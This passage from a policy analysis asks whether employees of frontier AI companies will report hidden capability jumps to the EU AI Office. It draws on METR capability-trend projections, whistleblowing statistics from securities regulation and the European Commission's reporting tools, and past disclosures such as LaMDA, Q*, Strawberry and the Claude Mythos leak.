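On 11 June, the engineer still qualifies for protection only if nobody has taken appropriate action. If the Commission has opened proceedings by then, she should probably not go public, even if her colleagues are still using the model.

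### The deadlines and the pace of progress

METR's measure of AI progress offers one way to judge these delays. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this task length had doubled every 89 days on data since 2024, and about every 196 days on data since 2019. Later estimates fall between these figures. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and in June Anthropic put it at roughly four months.

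If a trend continues, the growth during a wait is:

growth factor = 2^(days waited ÷ doubling time in days)

| Wait before going public | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months (122 days) | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 days | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 194 days | 4.5 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |

For example, if the best models could complete 8-hour tasks when the engineer reported, on the fastest trend they would complete tasks of about 18 hours on day 102 and 36 hours on day 194. With a doubling time of four months, those tasks would be about 14 and 24 hours long.

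These projections are very uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and three of the four projections are above that limit. The later readings provide limited independent support because they seem to rely largely on METR's own data. Progress could slow, or it could speed up if AI takes over more of the research. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

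Even so, the public would often hear about an ordinary capability jump from the company first. The engineer has to wait 102 days, which is longer than both the six weeks before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card and METR's two-month average gap between internal and public models. Protected public disclosure is therefore more likely to reveal a jump that the company has hidden for an unusually long time.

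The delay matters less for proving that a company broke the law, since a risk assessment it skipped in March will still be missing in September. The AI Office can also begin investigating on the day a report arrives.

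## What past disclosures show

Some people at AI companies reveal what they know, so the argument's fourth premise, that insiders will report, is partly true. But most known cases reached the public through journalists, and most concerned a company's conduct. No insider is known to have revealed a hidden capability jump through an official whistleblower channel.

The best numbers on whistleblowing come from corporate fraud and securities law. They are only a rough guide for frontier AI, because people who discover a fraud usually know it is illegal, while people who see a surprising test result may not know whether anyone has broken a rule.

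### What insiders told AIWI

*AI Companies*, the page of AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies, draws on AIWI's interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies. A large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting would be useless, or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing.

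The same page quotes respondents to an anonymous survey. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A respondent to AIWI's 2025 survey, quoted in AIWI's comments on the AI Office's tool, thought a dedicated channel would help make whistleblowing routine.

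AIWI gives no number of respondents, response rate or percentages with these findings, so "a large share" could mean 30% or 80%. People also chose whether to take part, and those with worries may be more likely to answer an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The effect can be large. Suppose 10% of staff distrust their company's channels and are five times as likely to respond as everyone else:

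share of distrustful people in the sample = (0.10 × 5) ÷ (0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 36%

The survey could also understate staff's fears, since the most frightened may avoid surveys. The quotations are good evidence that these fears exist inside frontier companies, but they can't show how common they are.

In June 2026, AIWI was also recruiting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta for a survey developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The five-minute survey and its optional ten-minute extension cover what concerns staff might raise, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they would use. The survey's page showed no results at that point.

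The survey has to protect respondents' anonymity while checking that they work at a laboratory. Every question is optional, including the employer's name. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by controlling recruitment, asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removing contradictory responses. These checks should catch casual impostors, but perhaps not determined ones. The survey page also promises to collect no metadata, then says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This inconsistency might well deter nervous employees from taking part.

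### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who revealed each reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed the largest share (19%), ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) and the SEC (6%).

Ganz and Koch give a much higher figure. They cite a law review article for the claim that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The 40% and 19% figures probably cover different kinds of fraud and count whistleblowers differently. The 19% seems the better guide here because it comes from a defined set of large companies, and most frontier developers are now large companies.

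Both percentages cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they don't give the chance that an employee who knows about wrongdoing will report it. If employees revealed 19 out of 100 known frauds and another 200 never came to light, they revealed about 6% of the total. Employees would have known about many of the undiscovered frauds and kept quiet.

The study also found that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting reform of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards. A regulator with new powers, like the AI Office, might therefore come to depend less on people who volunteer information. But fraud leaves traces outside the company, such as unpaid suppliers, angry investors and accounts that don't add up. A model that stays on the company's own servers may leave none, so employees would probably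 make a larger share of the discoveries, and there might be fewer overall.

Money seems to affect who speaks up. Some American laws let people who expose fraud against the government share in the money recovered, and Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. In the version published in 2010, they concluded that reputation was generally a weak incentive. The AI Office offers no reward, and whistleblowers who remain anonymous don't gain a reputation for reporting.

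Most whistleblowers seem to report to their own company first. According to AIWI, the SEC's report for 2021 found that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had initially raised the matter internally. If the concern were a hidden jump in AI capabilities, an internal report could warn the company before any regulator heard of it.

### How many reports official channels receive

The SEC's whistleblower programme is far larger than anything in the EU. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, but two individuals sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, gives the total for 2024 as approximately 24,980. The total therefore rose by 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from just under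 11,000 to about 15,000. A few prolific senders can thus distort tip counts as a measure of wrongdoing or of people's courage in reporting it.

Most tips also have little in common with a report from inside an AI lab. When whistleblowers categorized their own tips, 28% chose market manipulation and 27% chose fraudulent securities offerings, both of which outsiders can often spot. Only 11% chose corporate disclosures and financial reporting, which is probably the closest match to a company misleading a regulator about a model.

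The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 2025, down from more than $255 million to 47 people in 2024. An award is 10–30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. The average award in 2025 was about $1.25 million, which is roughly what an engineer at Anthropic might receive in shares over four or five years, according to figures Ganz and Koch cite. An award of that size could make up for a lost job, but very few people receive one. The SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report.

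The report does not give the share of tips from abroad. Most came from inside the United States, and the leading foreign sources were Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. AIWI says 20% of the SEC's awards in 2021 went to people outside the country. If that is right, people do report to a foreign regulator, at least when it has a long record of enforcement and pays whistleblowers well. The AI Office does not yet have such a record or pay such awards, so the SEC's experience is only a limited reason to expect many reports from California.

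The Commission's older tools are a closer comparison, and they receive far fewer reports:

| Channel | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | Fiscal year 2025 | About 27,000, or 15,000 without the two most frequent senders |
| Commission's competition tool | Each year from 2017 to early 2023 | About 100 |
| Commission's Digital Markets Act tool | 30 April to 31 December 2024 | 20 |
| Commission's Digital Services Act tool | Since 2024 | No known published figure |

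The competition figure comes from the announcement of an extension to the tool, which IEU Monitoring and PYMNTS (2023) both reported. Anyone who knows about a cartel or another breach of competition law can use the tool, so some of the hundred messages a year presumably come from customers and rivals.

The Digital Markets Act figure is firmer because the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025) states it directly. By the end of 2024, the Act regulated seven of the largest online platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The tool therefore received about three submissions per company in its first eight months. The Commission does not say how many came from employees or led to anything. Its next report, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), describes a year of fines and investigations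 but gives no number for the tool.

The Digital Services Act whistleblower tool is perhaps the most similar to the AI Office's. The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* invites insiders to send memos, emails, data and internal research about harmful practices by very large platforms and search engines, anonymously if they wish. Without a count of the reports received, the tool's record can't help predict how AI staff will behave.

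If the AI Office received reports at the same rate as the Digital Markets Act tool, it would get about 30 a year, or roughly one for each company that received its information requests in August 2026. Those reports would cover everything from copyright to cybersecurity, so in some years none might concern a hidden capability jump. This is a guess from a single number, and the rate could be higher because AI staff may be more worried about their employers' products than staff at online marketplaces are.

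### How facts about unreleased models have come out

Facts about what unreleased models can do have reached the public several times. Four of the five cases below were included because they involved claims about capability, so the five are not a random sample.

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot model, LaMDA, was sentient. Google had announced LaMDA a year earlier but had not opened it to the public. Lemoine had tested it for months and taken his concern to managers, who rejected it. He also gave documents to a US senator's office, alleging religious discrimination, and published his conversations with the model. Google suspended him for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July.

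Insiders can reveal a capability even when they misinterpret it. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased language model, and claimed it was sentient. Few experts agreed, but the conversations showed the public how fluent the model had become, less than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The best-known report of a hidden advance concerns OpenAI. On 22 November 2023, five days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity. One source said a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild, which had made researchers optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the capability. The Verge then quoted a source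 who said the board had never received such a letter.

The researchers allegedly raised the matter inside OpenAI, and the public heard about it only because a crisis had sent reporters looking for explanations. Readers could not tell from the story whether the company had made a breakthrough, because schoolchild-level mathematics did not sound dangerous and the story gave no test scores for outsiders to compare with those of earlier models.

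In July 2024 Reuters reported on the same line of work, by then called Strawberry, after seeing an internal OpenAI document in May. A separate source said that OpenAI had tested a system that scored more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but Reuters could not establish whether that system was Strawberry. In September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which the press widely identified as the result of Strawberry. The test score became public about two months before the release, and a regulator could have asked OpenAI to confirm it.

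The April 2025 case concerned OpenAI's conduct. According to AIWI, insiders told journalists that the company had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. They also said that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period. This disclosure revealed no new capability, but it may be more useful to a regulator than the Q* story. If it usually takes two months to find a dangerous capability, a company that tests for a few days may not know what its model can do, and neither will anyone who relies on its Model Report.

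The fifth case is the draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which Fortune found in March 2026 in a data store that Anthropic had left open. The draft described a capability jump more clearly than any disclosure in the other cases, but no insider chose to disclose it.

| Case | Who revealed it, and how | Timing | Capability or conduct | Known role of an official channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | A named engineer, through the press and his own posts | Months after he began testing the model | Capability, wrongly interpreted | Documents to a senator's office, about alleged discrimination |
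| Q*, 2023 | Two unnamed people, through Reuters | Days after Altman's dismissal; date of the advance unclear | Capability, unverified | None |
| Strawberry, 2024 | Unnamed people and an internal document, through Reuters | About two months before release | Capability | None |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Unnamed insiders, through journalists | Date of the change unclear | Conduct | None |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Nobody deliberately; an open data store | Thirty days after widespread internal use began | Capability | None |

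The AI Office's tool opened only after the first four cases, which partly explains the absence of official channels. It existed by the time of the Mythos leak, and somebody at Anthropic could have used it during those thirty days without anyone else outside the Commission knowing.

A wider collection of cases contains less about capability. AIWI reviewed more than 70 disclosures and published 22, six from named people and 16 from anonymous ones. The anonymous disclosures date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all went through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. The examples AIWI describes include a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, sexual images of children produced by xAI's Grok model, and OpenAI's suppression of research on AI's economic harms. None of them reveals a model much stronger than those the public knew about.

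The example closest to a disclosure about capability is an allegation that Meta overstated a model's capability rather than understated it. Meta allegedly submitted a specially optimised version of the model for public benchmarks, so the version people could use was weaker than the scores suggested.

AIWI built its collection from public sources, which leave out reports that stayed confidential. This partly explains why all 16 anonymous disclosures it found went through journalists. The same limitation makes it hard to accept AIWI's suggestion that anonymous reporting now far outpaces named disclosure. The named cases also took years to develop, and some people who were anonymous in 2025 may identify themselves later.

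The named cases show that authorities can act on insiders' reports. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Shane Jones of Microsoft wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate about violent and sexual images from the company's image generator, and Microsoft later updated some of its safety features. In both cases, officials could examine a product already on sale, but when a report concerns an internal model, they have nothing to examine until the company cooperates.

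### Why so few disclosures concern capability

Fear is the most obvious explanation, and there is good evidence for it. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he remains unemployed. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study, led by Alessia Vlasceanu, which found that engineers recognised and cared about ethical problems but that raising concerns harmed their careers. This fits with the survey respondent who expected subtle consequences. Retaliation is much harder to prove in court when it takes the form of a missed promotion rather than a dismissal, even with the Directive's reversed burden of proof.

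Companies have also become better at finding sources. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news articles with those records and identify employees who had seen the leaked information. Internal channels may not feel safer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that internal reports at OpenAI go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

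Fear of retaliation alone should push people towards the AI Office rather than the press. A confidential report produces no article for a company to analyse, and it usually has stronger legal protection. If staff still prefer journalists, they may not know about the AI Office's reporting tool, or they may expect a newspaper story to achieve more. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing, and recommend deadlines for regulators to respond. The AI Office has such deadlines, but it has no public example of a tip that changed something.

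Money and loyalty are harder to assess. An employee with a large shareholding loses money if her report delays a profitable release, and rules against retaliation can't prevent that loss, even if the company never finds out who sent the report. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth, which is more than a regulator can reasonably expect from its sources. Loyalty may matter as much, since many researchers join a laboratory because they believe it will handle powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals. None of the surveys or studies separates loyalty from fear as a reason for staying silent.

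Doubt about what is reportable best explains why disclosures about conduct outnumber those about capability. An employee who learns that her company has cut its safety tests from months to days can see that something may be wrong. If she learns instead that a new model has doubled its predecessor's score, she may not be worried, and even if she is, she may not know of any duty the company has broken. AIWI's interviewees often did not understand their own company's reporting rules, so they are unlikely to have studied Article 55.

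There may also be little to report. Internal models have recently been only about two months ahead of public ones on average, and someone who expects an announcement in six weeks has little reason to take a risk now. This plausibly explains silence about ordinary releases, but not about a jump that a company hid for a year, though nobody can show that any company has done so. A low number of reports can also be a sign of a poor reporting system as well as of good behaviour. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, in which more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines.

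The number of people who know about a jump probably matters more than any of these motives. If each of them independently has the same chance of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people who know)

If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting, a figure invented for illustration, a scaffolding team of five would produce at least one report about 2.5% of the time, a group of 50 about 22% of the time, and 500 users of a new model about 92% of the time. In reality, the decisions are not independent. Each of the 500 might assume that somebody else has already written to the AI Office, or the company's lawyers might have told all of them at the same meeting that the law didn't apply.
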